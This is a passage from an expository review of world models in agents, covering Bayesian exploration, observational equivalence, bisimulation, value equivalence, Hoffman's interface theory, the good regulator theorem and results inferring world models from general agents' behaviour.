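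A more serious objection is that some mistakes are permanent. Suppose the risky option either succeeds with probability 0.8, as before, or destroys the agent's ability to earn anything from the first try onwards. The agent gives the good case a weight of 0.2. If N choices remain, a try would gain 0.3N points in the good case and lose 0.5N in the bad one. The average is 0.2 × 0.3N − 0.8 × 0.5N = −0.34N, so a longer future makes the try less attractive. The agent should refuse unless it gives the good case a weight of more than 0.625. If the good case is true, the agent will never correct its false belief. Even so, forcing it to explore would be reckless given what it knows.

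Leike and Hutter discuss BayesExp, an agent Tor Lattimore designed to explore more than AIXI does. In every environment in AIXI's class, the average gap between BayesExp's expected reward and the best it could still achieve tends to zero, whichever universal computer defines its prior. To achieve this, BayesExp has to take actions that it considers very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. Judging an agent by this gap is also too lenient about disasters, because the gap is measured against the best the agent could do from its present position, so an agent that has fallen into a trap where nothing it does matters has a gap of zero.

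The conflict disappears if the agent can recover from every mistake. Leike and Hutter cite a result that a Bayesian agent comes to act optimally without added exploration if the environment is *ergodic*, meaning the agent can always get back to any state, and the agent's planning horizon grows without limit. In other environments, an agent that faces a possibly fatal option needs evidence from a source other than its own attempts. It might watch someone else try the option or test it in a simulation, but it then has to assume the results apply to its own case.

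## What the model has to match to be good enough

The real process is usually too complicated for an agent to copy in full, so its model can match only some parts of it. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) gives the example of a model of the atmosphere, which needs to capture what matters for the weather forecast and can leave out the rest.

Under the strictest standard, the model must have the same hidden states as the real process and the same transitions between them. A weaker standard requires only that the model assign the same probabilities to observations, whatever hidden states it uses to calculate them. Another requires only that the agent make the same decisions as it would with the true model.

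### Two models that no readings can separate

The two-state machine keeps its state with probability 0.9, and its sensor is right 80 per cent of the time. Suppose a rival model has a perfect sensor and a machine with four conditions. The sensor reads "A" in conditions 1 and 4 and "B" in conditions 2 and 3. The conditions have starting probabilities of 0.4, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.1, in order, and the machine then moves between them as follows.

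| Present condition | Next is 1 (reads "A") | Next is 2 (reads "B") | Next is 3 (reads "B") | Next is 4 (reads "A") |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 or 2 | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| 3 or 4 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.72 | 0.18 |

The rival model gives "A", "A" a probability of 0.4 × 0.74 + 0.1 × 0.26 = 0.322, the same as the two-state model does. The two models also assign the same probability to every longer sequence, because conditions 1 and 2 behave like state A with the sensor right and wrong, and conditions 3 and 4 behave like state B with the sensor right and wrong. Statisticians call such models *observationally equivalent*. An agent that starts with even odds between them will still have even odds after any number of readings.

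If the agent earns a point for each "A", it will make the same choices with either model. But suppose someone offers to sell it a better sensor. Under the two-state model, the new sensor would help it track the machine, but under the four-condition model, the old sensor is already perfect. So models that agree on all present observations can still lead to different decisions.

### The mirroring dispute

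Researchers in active inference disagree about whether an agent's model has to share the structure of its environment. According to *A coalgebraic perspective on predictive processing*, some hold that a brain that minimises free energy comes to mirror the world. In the more formal versions of this view, the brain's internal states synchronise with external states, provided a suitable map between the two exists.

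Critics reply that the environment is necessarily more complex than the brain, and that a model for guiding action can leave out most of it. They also point to simulations in which agents, such as Tschantz and colleagues' artificial bacteria, do well with these "action-oriented" models. Standard treatments of active inference now accept that the model's hidden states "may or may not be isomorphic" to external ones, meaning that their structures may or may not match one to one.

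The two models of the machine support the critics on this point. Every sequence has the same surprisal under both models, and with exact inference free energy equals surprisal, so an agent that used the four-condition model could not lower its free energy by changing to the two-state one. Only a prior preference for simpler models would give it a reason to change.

### Bisimulation

*A coalgebraic perspective on predictive processing* proposes a way to reconcile the two sides. It treats the generative model and the real process as two POMDPs with the same possible actions and observations, and compares their behaviour, meaning the observations each produces over time.

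The main tool is *bisimulation*, an idea from theoretical computer science. A bisimulation matches the states of two systems. Matched states produce each observation with the same probability and, after any given action, lead to matching states with the same probabilities. Suppose the real machine also has a casing that is sometimes warm and sometimes cold. If the temperature affects neither the readings nor the switching, "A and warm" and "A and cold" both match the model's state A, and a model that ignores temperature behaves exactly like the machine.

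The paper considers three versions of this test. One compares individual states, and the four-condition model fails it. In condition 1 the sensor is certain to read "A", and neither state of the two-state machine has that property. The paper rejects this version as too strict.

Another version compares how Bayesian beliefs about the states change over time, without comparing observations. This is too weak, because any two systems pass if nothing about them can be observed from outside.

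The paper's preferred version compares probability distributions over states. Two distributions are equivalent if they give the same probabilities for the observation and if every action leads them to equivalent distributions. By this definition, state A is equivalent to a distribution with 0.8 on condition 1 and 0.2 on condition 2. Both give "A" a probability of 0.8 now and 0.74 at the next step, and their predictions remain the same at every later step.

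However, this test compares predictions for each future step separately, without updating the distributions on the readings in between. For example, if there is no reset button and both systems start from even odds, the real machine and the false model with a staying probability of 0.7 both give "A" a probability of 0.5 at every future step. The test therefore counts their starting distributions as equivalent, even though successive readings agree 64.4 per cent of the time in the real machine and 57.2 per cent in the false model. To exclude such cases, one could also require the two systems' predictions to keep agreeing after both have taken in the same readings.

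The paper also acknowledges that it covers only discrete probabilities, leaves out learning and the choice of actions, and describes the match a successful agent would reach without explaining how the agent would reach it. The match also has to be exact. A model can be far simpler than the world and still match it, but only if the extra complexity never affects the observations, and much of the complexity in a forest affects what an animal there observes. Researchers in reinforcement learning, which studies agents that learn from rewards, often use approximate versions of this requirement that measure how far two states are from matching.

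The paper is motivated by the idea that a model is good enough if it lets the agent achieve what it prefers, but its definition requires the model to predict every observation correctly, including those irrelevant to the agent's preferences.

### Getting the values right

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, base their standard on decisions. The *value* of a state under a policy is the total reward the agent can expect from there, with later rewards counting for less. To calculate it, an agent starts with some guess v at the value of each state and repeatedly applies the *Bellman update*:

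new v(s) = Σ π(a|s) [r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′|s, a) v(s′)].

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s, r is the immediate reward, p gives the probability of each next state s′, and γ is a number below 1 that discounts future rewards. Two models are *value equivalent* for a set of policies and a set of functions v if they give the same update for every pairing of a policy with a function from those sets.

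Suppose the set includes a policy and its true values. Updating those values under the real process leaves them unchanged, so updating them under a value-equivalent model does too. In any model, only one set of values stays unchanged under the policy's update, so the policy's values in the model are its true values, even if the model's transition probabilities are wrong.

For example, suppose a machine can be working, dirty or broken, and these states are worth 10, 4 and 0 points. The true probabilities that a working machine will be in each state at the next step are 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04, so its expected value is 9 + 0.24 = 9.24. A model with probabilities 0.924, 0 and 0.076 also gives 9.24, so it is value equivalent here, although it implies that a working machine never becomes dirty.

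Suppose the agent also has to plan for a second owner, who values a dirty machine at 0 and a broken one at 4, perhaps as scrap. The true expected value is 9.16, but the model gives 9.54. Only the true probabilities give the right answer for both owners. Each new function v adds an equation that the model's probabilities have to satisfy, so an agent with enough different goals needs the true transition probabilities for the actions its policies take.

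Value equivalence lets an agent with limited memory ignore what it does not need. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) contrasts this with classical methods, which fit a model without regard to its eventual use and may devote effort to irrelevant detail. Grimm and colleagues argue that the principle helps explain the success of several systems, including MuZero, which plans moves in Go, chess and video games with a learned model.

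But the model may be useless for a new task. Checking the model is also somewhat circular, because the agent needs to know the true values to tell whether its model gives them. In practice, the agent has to estimate them from the rewards it receives, and it gets little information about policies it never tries.

### Small errors that reverse a decision

An agent can choose the worse action even when its model's predictions are almost right. *Dual-Frontier* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example. Suppose success is worth 100 points, and one action succeeds with probability 0.5. Another succeeds with probability 0.495, but the model predicts 0.505. The model is never wrong by more than 0.01, yet the agent chooses the second action, which is worse. However small the model's error is, this can still happen if the two actions' success probabilities are close enough.

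A model can be wrong about every outcome and still lead to perfect decisions. Suppose each outcome includes a light that has no effect on rewards. The light is always off in the world and always on in the model, which is otherwise accurate. The model gives every real outcome a probability of zero, but it evaluates every policy correctly.

In the counterexample, the wrong choice costs only half a point on average. An agent that chooses the best plan according to its model can lose a lot from small errors only if the errors accumulate. When the rewards are known and lie between 0 and 1 per step, Zhu and colleagues' bounds limit the agent's loss over H steps to

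H(H − 1)ε,

where ε is the largest error in the model's transition probabilities. With an ε of 0.01, the loss is at most 0.9 points over ten steps. Over 100 steps the limit is 99 points out of a possible 100, so it guarantees almost nothing. (An agent with a badly designed decision rule can also lose a lot over one step, for example if it changes its choice whenever some irrelevant prediction rises above zero.)

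Zhu and colleagues propose that an agent should depart from its usual behaviour only if

predicted advantage − bound on model error − bound on estimation error > 0.

Otherwise it should keep its usual behaviour and, if the change still looks promising, test the model further. The theorem behind this rule assumes that the model and the world have the same states and actions, that rewards are bounded, and that the task lasts a fixed number of steps. Above all, it assumes a valid bound on the model's error.

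Such a bound takes a lot of data to establish. One method samples the real result of every action in every state. Suppose a world has 16 states and four actions, and a perfect model predicts an advantage of 1 point over four steps. To certify that advantage with a 5 per cent risk of error, the formula requires about 5,700 samples of each of the 64 state-action combinations. A less demanding method estimates the error from earlier decisions, but it works only if the new decisions resemble the old ones. It also limits harmful changes only as a share of all the agent's decisions, and they can make up a larger share of the changes the agent accepts.

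In simulated worlds of that size, the rule reduced harmful uses of the model from 5.10 to 0.30 per cent of 11,520 requests. Zhu and colleagues also tested the rule on language models that call software tools, with a second model proposing corrections. On one benchmark, API-Bank, Llama-3.1-8B succeeded 65 per cent of the time alone, 67 per cent when it accepted every correction and 99 per cent with the rule. The 99 per cent result is possible only if the original and corrected calls almost never both failed on the same request, so a replication would be useful.

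Bad results alone do not show whether an agent's model needs correcting. Zhu and colleagues prove that when an agent does badly, its record may fit two explanations equally well: errors in its model led it to choose badly, or it would have chosen badly even with the true model. The explanations may differ only in what would have happened after an action the agent never took.

### Does fitness beat truth?

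The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman argues that evolution favours perception that hides reality. His *interface theory* compares perception to a computer desktop, whose icons are useful because they do not show the circuits behind them. *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*, which Hoffman co-wrote with Prakash, Stephens and others, supports this theory with a theorem about two strategies.

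An animal chooses between territories using what it perceives of each. With the "Truth" strategy, it finds the most probable state of each territory and picks the territory whose most probable state has the highest fitness. With the "Fitness-only" strategy, it averages fitness over all possible states, weighted by their posterior probabilities. Suppose the animal does best with a moderate amount of water, so that amounts of 10, 30, 40, 50, 60 and 90 give it a fitness of 0, 5, 8, 10, 8 and 0, respectively.

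| Territory | Posterior over amounts of water | Fitness of the most probable amount | Expected fitness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X | 50 (0.4), 10 (0.3), 90 (0.3) | 10 | 4.0 |
| Y | 30 (0.4), 40 (0.3), 60 (0.3) | 5 | 6.8 |

"Truth" picks X and "Fitness-only" picks Y, which is better on average. According to the abstract of the published version of *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*, the advantage of "Fitness-only" grows with the size of the perceptual space.

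The theorem's mathematics is sound, but the names of its two strategies are misleading. Both start from the same posterior over states of the world. "Truth" then keeps only the most probable state, while "Fitness-only" uses the whole posterior to maximise expected utility, as a Bayesian agent would. The theorem therefore favours using everything the animal knows over using a single best guess. Prakash and colleagues also assume that the animal knows the right prior and how states of the world produce perceptions. If it did not, it could miscalculate expected fitness, and "Fitness-only" could pick the worse territory.

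A better argument for Hoffman is that the animal need not calculate a posterior, since evolution could attach the right expected fitness to each perception. If the fitness function stayed fixed, the animal would need only one number per perception, and nothing in its head would have to represent water. But Prakash and colleagues note that fitness also depends on the animal's state and on what it is doing, such as feeding or mating, and they hold these constant for the theorem.

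### Animals with more than one goal

Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022), in *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations*, ask what happens when goals vary. They imagine a frog whose eggs hatch only in moderately salty water. If laying eggs were its only goal, the frog could perceive very fresh and very salty water as the same, since they are equally bad for its eggs. But suppose it also eats fly larvae, and the best ones live in fresh water. Its payoffs, invented here for illustration, might be as follows.

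| Water | Payoff for laying eggs | Payoff for feeding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fresh | 0 | 10 |
| Slightly salty | 10 | 6 |
| Salty | 10 | 2 |
| Very salty | 0 | 0 |

The frog can treat two kinds of water as the same without loss only if they have equal payoffs for every goal. No two kinds in the table do, so the frog has to tell all four apart. The same thing happened with value equivalence, where each further set of values ruled out more false models.

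Berke and colleagues simulated the evolution of perceptual systems, with agents that earned better payoffs more likely to pass theirs on. Earlier simulations with a single goal had favoured systems tuned to payoffs over accurate ones. The difference between the two kinds of system disappeared as the number of independent goals increased.

Hoffman's supporters could answer that evolution might tune perception to the average payoff over all goals. Berke and colleagues reply that an animal needs to know the payoff for what it is doing now. In the table, the four kinds of water have average payoffs of 5, 8, 6 and 0, so a hungry frog guided by the average would go to slightly salty water when fresh water is best.

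Berke and colleagues' argument assumes that the goals are largely independent and that perception is inflexible. A hundred goals that all favour moderately salty water would add nothing to one such goal. If the frog's perception changed completely whenever it became hungry, the frog could use a separate interface for each goal. They argue that human vision is inflexible, since a stick looks much the same whether you want to burn it or fight with it.

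Both assumptions seem reasonable for people, but less so for an animal with few goals or with senses dedicated to one task. The result also covers only features that affect some goal. It does not settle Hoffman's more radical claim that space and time may have no basis in reality, because the modeller decides what counts as real in the simulation. An animal could meet all its goals using a quite different internal description, as long as it kept the distinctions those goals require.

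### When hidden variables correspond to something real

A model's hidden variables need not correspond to anything in the world, and some of them are not even necessary for prediction. One agent might explain a series of coin tosses by an unknown bias, with a uniform prior over its possible values. Another might have no such variable and always give heads a probability of

(heads so far + 1) / (tosses so far + 2).

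The two agents agree on the probability of every sequence. For heads, heads, tails, both give 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12. They differ only when the situation changes. If a new person takes over the tossing, an agent that regards the bias as a property of the coin expects it to persist, while the counting rule doesn't specify whether to restart the count.

The question matters for goals because people usually care about how things are, not just how they look. The owner of the two-state machine may want it to be in state A, and would gain nothing if an agent stuck a label reading "A" over the display. An agent that cares about the hidden state would avoid this mistake only if its hidden variable corresponds to the right thing. In the four-condition model, "the machine is in A" translates as conditions 1 and 2. A designer who chose conditions by their readings would pick 1 and 4, and a machine in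 B with a faulty sensor would then satisfy the agent's goal.

People mostly agree about which hidden things exist, such as trees, illnesses and other people's moods. This may be because the world makes some variables much more useful than others. But people who grow up with the same language also learn the same categories, so their agreement is weaker evidence for this than it looks.

More varied observations can narrow the choice of model. Suppose 21 sensors watch the two-state machine, each is right 80 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is wrong about once in 1,000 steps. A model that uses some of the sensors to predict the others well has to track something that almost always matches the machine's real state. A model that treats the sensors as perfect could still give the same probabilities, but it would need more than four million conditions, one for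 every combination of machine state and sensor errors. A prior that favours simple models would give the two-state model much more weight, although the readings would never rule out the larger one.

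## Theorems that infer a model from successful behaviour

A designer who gives an agent a generative model can compare that model with the world piece by piece. An animal or a trained neural network usually has no such model written down, and an outsider can most easily see only that it does well. Several theorems are attempts to infer something about a model from that success. They are motivated by the idea that an agent could not keep doing the right thing in a complicated world unless something in it reflected how the world works. The definition of success varies greatly between the theorems, and "model" has four different senses across them.

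### The good regulator theorem

The oldest of these theorems comes from cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) wanted to show that making a model is necessary for regulation, rather than optional. An engineer who had to control the traffic around an airport could then start building a model without fear of wasting time, and neuroscientists would know that the brain, as a regulator for survival, has to model its environment.

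In their set-up, a system is in some state, a regulator responds, and the state and the response together determine an outcome. The regulator succeeds if the outcomes have the lowest possible entropy, meaning they are as predictable as possible. According to the theorem, the simplest regulator that succeeds chooses its response as a function of the system's state.

The proof starts with a regulator that, in one state, sometimes gives a response that leads to outcome 1 and sometimes one that leads to outcome 2. If in that state it always produced whichever of the two outcomes is more common overall, the entropy of the outcomes would fall, so the regulator is not optimal. All the responses that an optimal regulator gives in one state must therefore lead to the same outcome, and using only one of them would not change the entropy.

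Conant and Ashby call the resulting function a model of the system, but it can be a very poor one. Suppose the two-state machine stays as it is unless someone presses the reset button, which puts it in state A. A brick resting on the button gives the outcome A every time, so the entropy is zero. The brick's response is a constant function of the machine's state, which makes the brick a model of the machine by the theorem's standard. If another button always put the machine in B, a brick on that button would be just as successful, because success here means low entropy, and a predictable outcome has low entropy whether or not anyone wants it.

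Conant and Ashby concede that the word "every" in their title is too strong. If two buttons both reset the machine, a regulator that picks one at random succeeds as well as one that always presses the same button, but its response is not a function of the state. They call such regulators "unnecessarily complex". According to *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, the paper has more than 1,700 citations, and people still debate whether it proves the claim in its title.

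### Wentworth's repair

Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, calls the paper's title and summary perhaps the most misleading he has seen on a mathematical paper. He points out that the proof lets the regulator respond to the system's state directly, so a regulator that merely copied the state to its output would count as a model too. His first changes are modest. The regulator sees only some data about the state, and it maximises expected utility. If two sets of data give the same posterior over the state, they pose the same decision problem, so a regulator with no needless variation responds to both in the same way. Its response is therefore a function of the posterior. (*A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* extends a related version to outcomes that depend partly on chance.)

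This still shows only that the regulator behaves as if it calculates a posterior, not that it actually does so. To prove a stronger result, Wentworth adds a memory. The regulator receives some data, chooses what to store, and later receives more data that determine which decision it faces.

Suppose the engineer who knows the machine's true staying probability of 0.9 sees three readings and writes a note. Later, using only the note, the engineer must decide whether to buy a ticket that pays 1 point if the machine was in A at the third step. The probability of A at that step is 0.56 after the readings "A", "A", "B", 0.75 after "A", "B", "A", and 0.95 after "A", "A", "A". If the ticket always costs 0.5 points, the engineer only needs to write "buy" in all three cases. If the ticket could have any price, the note has to record the probability itself, because at a price of 0.65, for example, the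 engineer should buy in the second case but not in the first. The shortest note that works records only this probability, so any two sequences of readings that give A the same probability lead to the same note.

Wentworth's theorem generalises this. The stored information must correspond one to one with the posterior if the regulator decides optimally, stores as little as it can, and faces a rich enough set of possible decisions. The set is rich enough if, for any two posteriors the regulator might reach, at least one decision has a different best answer under each.

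The posterior that the regulator stores depends on which probabilities define the best decision. If its decisions are optimal under the real frequencies, it stores the reference posterior. The agent that assumes a staying probability of 0.7 makes the best decisions by its own expectations, and after "A", "A", "B" its note would contain 0.31.

This is the only theorem in this section that draws a conclusion about what is inside the agent, and it needs demanding conditions to do so. Memory must be scarce, because a regulator that kept a complete recording of the readings could make perfect decisions without storing a posterior. The proof also needs exact optimality, but no finite memory can hold a probability to unlimited precision. One reader of the post concluded that neural networks trained on complex, open-ended tasks will build and use internal models. This may well be right, but showing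 it would require a version of the theorem for regulators that are only roughly optimal, and evidence that training produces them.

### Beliefs that an observer can attribute

Artificial life researchers have built many robots and simulated creatures that do their tasks with no apparent model, which seems to contradict Conant and Ashby's title. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem that also covers these cases, but it changes what "having a model" means.

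For example, suppose a thermostat must keep a room between 18 and 22 degrees. The temperature rises by one degree at each step when the heating is on and falls by one degree when it is off. After each step, a sensor reports "low" at 19 degrees or below, "medium" at 20, and "high" at 21 or above. The thermostat turns the heating on at "low", turns it off at "high", and leaves it as it is at "medium".

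If the heating is on at 19 degrees, the room warms to 20 and then 21, where the heating switches off, then cools to 20 and then 19, where it switches on again. This cycle contains four combinations of thermostat state and room temperature. All four satisfy the goal, and once the system is in one of them, it always stays within the four. Virgo and colleagues call a non-empty set with these properties a *regulating set*, and they define a good regulator as an agent for which one exists.

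They then read the agent's beliefs off the regulating set, R. When the agent is in state x, an observer attributes to it the belief that the environment is in one of the states

{y : (x, y) is in R}.

The thermostat's "on" state stands for the belief that the room is at 19 or 20 degrees. After one more step of heating, the room must be at 20 or 21, and if the sensor then reads "high", it must be at 21. The thermostat switches to "off", which stands for the belief "20 or 21". This belief is less specific than the evidence supports, which the definition allows, but it still includes the true temperature. These beliefs are sets of possibilities without probabilities, and they change much as a Bayesian's would when evidence rules some possibilities out.

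The theorem states that an agent is a good regulator of an environment if and only if an observer can interpret the agent as having beliefs about that environment that update consistently and always imply that its goal is met. The agent need not be optimal or observe everything. The theorem also covers animals that regulate themselves, so an observer can interpret an organism that keeps its body temperature in range as having beliefs about its surroundings.

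The drawback is that the conclusion provides little information about the agent itself. Virgo and colleagues stress that an observer *can* interpret the agent in this way, but does not have to. The thermostat's regulating set could also be wider, and a different set gives it different beliefs.

| Heating | Belief with the narrow regulating set | Belief with a wider one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| On | 19 or 20 degrees | 18, 19, 20 or 21 degrees |
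| Off | 20 or 21 degrees | 19, 20, 21 or 22 degrees |

Both rows of beliefs update consistently, and no fact about the thermostat makes one of them the correct one. The observer also has to decide what counts as the agent and what its goal is. The theorem doesn't require the environment to be the agent's real one either. If a thermostat would also succeed in a quite different room it has never been in, an observer may equally well interpret it as having beliefs about that room.

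Even a doorstop qualifies as having a model. It has only one state, so its attributed belief, that the door is in one of the positions where things go well, never changes. Virgo and colleagues call this interpretation trivial and contrast the doorstop with a detective, whose state changes with each clue until only one suspect is left. They suggest that most interesting systems lie somewhere between the two, but they do not yet have a way to measure where. Their theorem also assumes that the agent and the environment are deterministic, and they say that extending it to random ones is not obvious.

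This resolves the conflict with artificial life by making it easy for an agent to count as having a model. As Virgo and colleagues say, the beliefs are the regulating set under another description, so attributing them to the agent tells us nothing beyond the fact that it succeeds. Whether the attribution is worth making depends on how much the beliefs vary with the agent's state.

### Agents that can pursue many goals

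Unlike a thermostat, which has one goal, the agents considered in *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) can pursue a great many. The paper reaches a much stronger conclusion about them. It shows that one can calculate the real transition probabilities of such an agent's environment from the agent's choices, to within a known error.

They assume an environment with finitely many states, all visible to the agent, and at least two actions. The transition probabilities never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other, so there are no traps. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as "eventually reach the kitchen, then at the next step turn on the dishwasher", or a choice between several sequences, any of which will do. The number of subgoals in the longest sequence is the goal's *depth*. The agent is a rule that picks an action for each goal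 and history. Richens and colleagues assume nothing about how it works, but they require that for every goal of depth n or less,

the agent's chance of success ≥ (1 − δ) × the best possible chance.

Economists and computer scientists call a condition like this a *regret bound*. An agent with a failure rate δ of 0.2 succeeds at least 80 per cent as often as a perfect agent would.

The two-state machine can illustrate how choices reveal probabilities. Suppose the agent can now see whether the machine is in A or B, and an outsider wants to know how likely the machine is to stay in A when the agent waits. The outsider gives the agent a goal that it can meet in either of two ways. If the agent's first action is to wait, the machine must stay in A at most r times in ten later trials. If its first action is to press the reset button, the machine must stay in A more than r times in the ten trials.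 Each trial consists of waiting once while the machine is in A. The agent cannot influence what happens in a trial, so it can only choose the more likely alternative, and its first action shows the outsider which one that is.

| r | Chance of at most r stays | Chance of more than r stays | First action of a perfect agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 | 0.07 | 0.93 | Press |
| 8 | 0.26 | 0.74 | Press |
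| 9 | 0.65 | 0.35 | Wait |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | Wait |

The outsider sees only the last column. The agent changes sides at 9, so the outsider can infer that 9 is the median number of stays in ten trials, which requires a staying probability between about 0.84 and 0.93. With 100 trials, the range narrows to between 0.894 and 0.904. If the agent is imperfect, the point at which it changes sides is less informative. With a δ of 0.2, it may choose the less likely alternative, but only when that alternative has a chance of at least 44 per cent.

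In general, if p is the true probability of a transition, the error of the estimate is at most

√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For a p of 0.9 and a δ of 0.2, the limit on the error is 0.047 at a depth of 101 and 0.015 at a depth of 1,001. The error tends to zero as the depth grows, even if the agent fails far more often than a perfect one. Rare events are an exception in practice. For a transition with a probability of 0.001, the limit at a depth of 101 is 0.005, five times the probability, so an agent could meet the requirement without knowing that the transition ever happens.

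Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of an agent with goals only for the next step never determine the transition probabilities. In the machine example, such an agent should press the button if it wants the machine in A and wait if it wants it in B. These rules are optimal whatever the staying probability is, so the agent's behaviour does not reveal it.

They conclude that a general agent cannot be trained without learning a model of the world. This opposes a view that the roboticist Rodney Brooks made famous in 1991, that the world is its own best model and intelligent behaviour does not need internal representations. A sceptic could fairly object that the goals in the proof are mostly disguised questions about probabilities, so an agent that handles them all well must know the answers. But the proof uses only a small set of goals, and its requirement concerns only what the agent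 achieves, which is easier to check than what it represents. The previous section described a similar effect, where each additional goal ruled out more of the models that give the right values.

Real agents will not meet the requirement for every goal. Richens and colleagues trained agents on random experience in an environment with 20 states and five actions, and every agent failed completely at some goals. The theorem guarantees nothing in that case, but a simplified version of the method recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which fell as depth increased, at about the rate in the formula. This shows that the method can tolerate such failures, but the experiment used only one kind of small, randomly generated environment, so the result may not generalise.

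The recovered probabilities also do not always determine the direction of causation. If each state has two parts that change together, the same transition probabilities may fit both a world in which the first part influences the second and one in which the second influences the first. An agent that only has to achieve new goals does not need to know which is right, but according to earlier work by Richens and Everitt, an agent that has to cope with changes to the environment itself does.

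### Randomised agents and hidden states

Two of these assumptions, that the agent sees the state of the world and that it never chooses at random, exclude most of the agents in this subject. Cifuentes (2026) removes both in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*.

It is harder to infer a model from an agent that randomises. An agent that tosses a coin to choose between the two alternatives above succeeds half the time without knowing anything, so its failure rate relative to a perfect agent is at most one half. The extended theorem therefore requires δ to be below one half. The outsider looks for the value of r at which the agent's preferred first action changes, and the error is larger. For 100 trials with p = 0.9 and δ = 0.2, the error is at most 0.059, compared with 0.034 from the original formula for a deterministic agent.

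Cifuentes also shows that simpler goals are enough for deterministic agents. Written as a list of acceptable sequences, the goal with ten trials has 1,024 entries, one for each possible pattern of stays and switches. A goal with only two entries might be that the machine either stays in A 21 times in a row or switches at the first trial. The true chances are 0.109 and 0.1, so a perfect agent chooses the 21 stays. With 22 stays, the chance falls to 0.098 and the agent chooses the switch. Those two choices alone place the staying probability between 0.897 and 0.901.

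The extension to hidden states is more surprising because it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. Cifuentes explains that the goals in the proof require no navigation skill. In an environment without traps, an agent that moves at random will eventually carry out all the trials, with the same chances of success as an agent that can observe the states. Only the agent's first decision matters, and for that it needs to know the transition probability and do some arithmetic. It may achieve its goal without ever finding out. The result might fail if the agent also had to achieve its goal quickly.

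The theorem holds because the goals refer to the real hidden states. An agent could hardly learn to do well at such goals from its observations alone, since it could not tell when it had succeeded. Somebody who knew the hidden states would have to design or train it. Cifuentes points out that if the goals refer only to observations, an agent can be optimal without knowing the underlying world. For any goal about the machine's readings, for example, an agent could use either the two-state model or the equivalent four-condition one, and nobody could tell from its success which it used.

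### What behaviour leaves undetermined

A general guarantee for all deep goals may also be unrealistic. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that if an agent is not optimal, then for any failure rate below 1 there is a goal deep enough that the agent exceeds that rate. Their proof covers deterministic agents that choose by the current state and the goal, without remembering what they have already done. Small shortfalls can compound. If a goal requires a step 300 times, an agent that does that step 99 per cent as well as possible will succeed only about 5 per cent as often as a perfect agent. Since Richens and colleagues' error becomes small only at great depth, an imperfect agent may never perform well enough on deep enough goals for their theorem to be informative.

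Lu and colleagues therefore examine one transition at a time instead of the whole environment, using goals whose best chance of success depends only on that transition. Where the agent passes, its choices imply an estimate of the transition's probability, p. The error in this estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/n, apart from a term that depends on δ. When p = 0.9, δ = 0.01 and n = 100, the error is at most 0.006.

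However, deciding whether the agent has passed requires the true transition probability or a good estimate of it. An inspector with a reliable simulator can therefore use the procedure to audit which parts of the world the agent has mastered, but the procedure cannot help someone learn about an unknown world from a capable agent.

In one demonstration, agents moved through a maze with 625 states, planning with an explicit model that they had estimated from random walks. When Lu and colleagues put a key and a door at transitions that had passed the audit, the agents reliably fetched the key and opened the door by a nearly optimal route. They often got stuck in loops when the objects were a pen and paper at transitions that had failed. The demonstration shows that the audit can find the good parts of a model that is known to exist, but it does not test whether an agent without an explicit model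 has an implicit one.

Lu and colleagues also prove that if an agent does badly at some set of goals in the real world, one can construct a false model in which the same behaviour is nearly optimal. Suppose the machine is in B, the goal is to have it in A at the next step, and the agent waits. In reality, pressing the button always works and waiting works one time in ten. But in a world where a machine in B always switches to A by itself, waiting is optimal. An outsider who assumes that the agent plans well will infer this false model from its behaviour. The agent may actually believe the false model, or it may have an accurate model and plan badly. Zhu and colleagues' result about agents with poor records, described in the previous section, has the same implication.

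### Recovering P or recovering P*

What an outsider can correctly infer from the behaviour of the agent that assumes a staying probability of 0.7 depends on what the outsider assumes about the agent. Given the goal with ten trials, the agent expects a median of 7 stays, so it changes sides at 7. At that point it chooses an alternative with a real chance of 0.07 over one with a chance of 0.93. An outsider who assumed that the agent was competent would wrongly conclude that the machine's staying probability is between about 0.65 and 0.74. An outsider who assumed only that the agent acts sensibly on its own beliefs would correctly take that range as what the agent believes about the machine.

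Richens and colleagues' theorem assumes that the agent succeeds in the real environment, so an observer can use it to recover the real process, P*, from the agent's behaviour. If the observer assumes instead that the agent does nearly as well as possible according to its own model, P, the same calculation recovers P with the same error bound. Behaviour alone does not determine which assumption is correct, so the observer also has to check whether the agent succeeds in the real environment.

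The second assumption resembles an older family of results called *representation theorems*. The statistician Leonard Savage proved that if an agent's preferences obey certain axioms, the agent chooses as if it were maximising expected utility under some set of beliefs. Richens and colleagues object that one may be able to fit beliefs and a utility function even to an agent that acts purely at random, and it would be odd to conclude that random action requires a model of the world. An *as-if* model of this kind summarises behaviour and may have nothing to do with what the agent has learned.

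### In the agent or in the description?

The broadest claim is the *free energy principle*, the theory behind active inference. According to this principle, anything that persists as a distinct thing, with a boundary between itself and its surroundings, will look as if it minimises free energy under a model of those surroundings. Friston says that "an agent does not have a model", but is one. Virgo and colleagues note that some formal versions of the principle map internal states to external ones in a way that resembles their own method of reading beliefs off a regulating set. They add that their work grew partly out of an attempt to understand the principle without its approximations and technical assumptions. They do not know whether the two approaches are precisely related.

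Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, has objected that whether a system learns a model is a contingent fact, which one can establish only by studying how the system works. The doorstop is an example in his favour, since it persists and an observer can attribute a belief to it, but it learns nothing. A principle that applied to both doorstops and brains could not explain why only brains learn.

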